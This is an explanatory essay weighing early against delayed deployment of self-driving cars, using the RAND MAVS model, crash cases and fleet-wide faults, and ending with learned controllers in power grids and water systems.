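Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the short run. A rough calculation shows why the long-run effect is larger. If automated cars drive 1 percent of American miles and are 10 percent safer than people, they save about 36 lives a year. If they drive 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer, they save about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day. So if a year of early use brings that later state forward by even one day, the earlier arrival saves more lives than the early cars' small safety advantage does. By the same arithmetic, releasing cars that are 10 percent more dangerous than people would cause about 36 extra deaths a year but still save lives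 overall, provided that each year of use sped up progress by at least a day.

The result therefore depends on whether early use speeds up progress, as the model assumes. In the model's technical documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) stress that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and that users supply those figures. Its result shows what follows from certain assumptions and is not a forecast. Kalra and Groves also disclose that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company, and say this did not influence the work.

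Experience since 2017 partly supports the assumption. Driving on roads exposed faults in how Waymo's cars handled floods and construction zones, and the company then worked to correct them. But a small fleet can reveal many faults. A fault that appears once in 1,000 car-days (days of driving by a single car) would turn up in about ten days on average in a fleet of 100. Large fleets have an advantage only with very rare faults. A fault that appears once in a million car-days would take about 27 years to turn up among 100 cars, but less than a year among 3,000. Approving cars in stages would therefore lose little of the early learning.

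### Objections to early deployment

Early systems may not be safer than human drivers. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when one of them killed Herzberg. Human drivers average about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so a fleet as safe as they are would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one death. A single death is weak evidence, but it suggests the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, even with a person on board to supervise. A regulator also could not confirm that a new system was 10 percent safer. Detecting a 20 percent improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles of driving, and detecting a 10 percent improvement takes about four times as many.

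The risk also falls partly on people who did not choose it. A passenger can decline a robotaxi, but Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco and Benavides were all outside the cars that hit them. A technology that saves 20 lives on net might save 50 people and kill 30 others. Ordinary road safety policy accepts such trade-offs, as with airbags, which have killed some people while saving many more. But the case for accepting them is weaker when a company earns money from the experiment and the people at risk cannot see the evidence.

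Kalra herself warned that a crash by even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to the most deaths of all. If releasing the cars a year earlier advances the technology by a year but adds a 20 percent chance of a public backlash that delays it by five, the expected gain and loss cancel out. So far the reactions have been much smaller. Uber's tests stopped for nine months after the Tempe crash, Waymo was free to keep driving in the same city after Cruise's crash, and China resumed issuing new permits within months of the stoppage in Wuhan. But none of these incidents killed several people at once, so they are a poor guide to how the public would react to one that did.

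The model's savings would also shrink if conventional cars became safer in the meantime, for example through better automatic braking. Early deployment in rich countries would do little soon to reduce road deaths worldwide, because about nine in ten happen in low- and middle-income countries, few of which have robotaxis.

The harm from delay is easier to estimate for a service that already exists. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, its cars avoid roughly 630 injury crashes a year at their spring 2026 mileage. If people drove themselves instead during a year's suspension, most of those crashes would return, but not all, because nobody would replace the empty trips between customers. Regulators would have to weigh those crashes against the fault they wanted to fix.

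### When one fault reaches everything

After a human driver causes a crash, a court can take away that driver's licence, but Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so California had good reason to suspend the whole fleet after one crash. Suspensions become more disruptive as people rely more on the service. If half a city's residents had given up their cars, grounding one company's fleet could keep them from work and hospital appointments, and regulators would be under pressure to let a doubtful system keep running. Several companies with different software would reduce this problem, because if one fleet had a fault, the others could stay on the road.

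A taxi company can park its cars while engineers look for a fault, but a power grid or water system has to keep working. In August 2003, an alarm program at an Ohio electricity company failed, so its operators did not notice that they were losing transmission lines, and about 50 million people in North America lost power. Official estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and a later study attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the blackout. The alarm program did not use machine learning, but a learned controller with a similar fault could do as much harm.

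Delaying AI control also does less harm at a utility than on the road. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so a safer automated driver could save many lives. Conventional grid and water controllers already work well, and a learned replacement would mostly save energy or money. An operator who keeps a learned controller in an advisory role for another year, with staff approving each recommendation, would give up only part of those savings.
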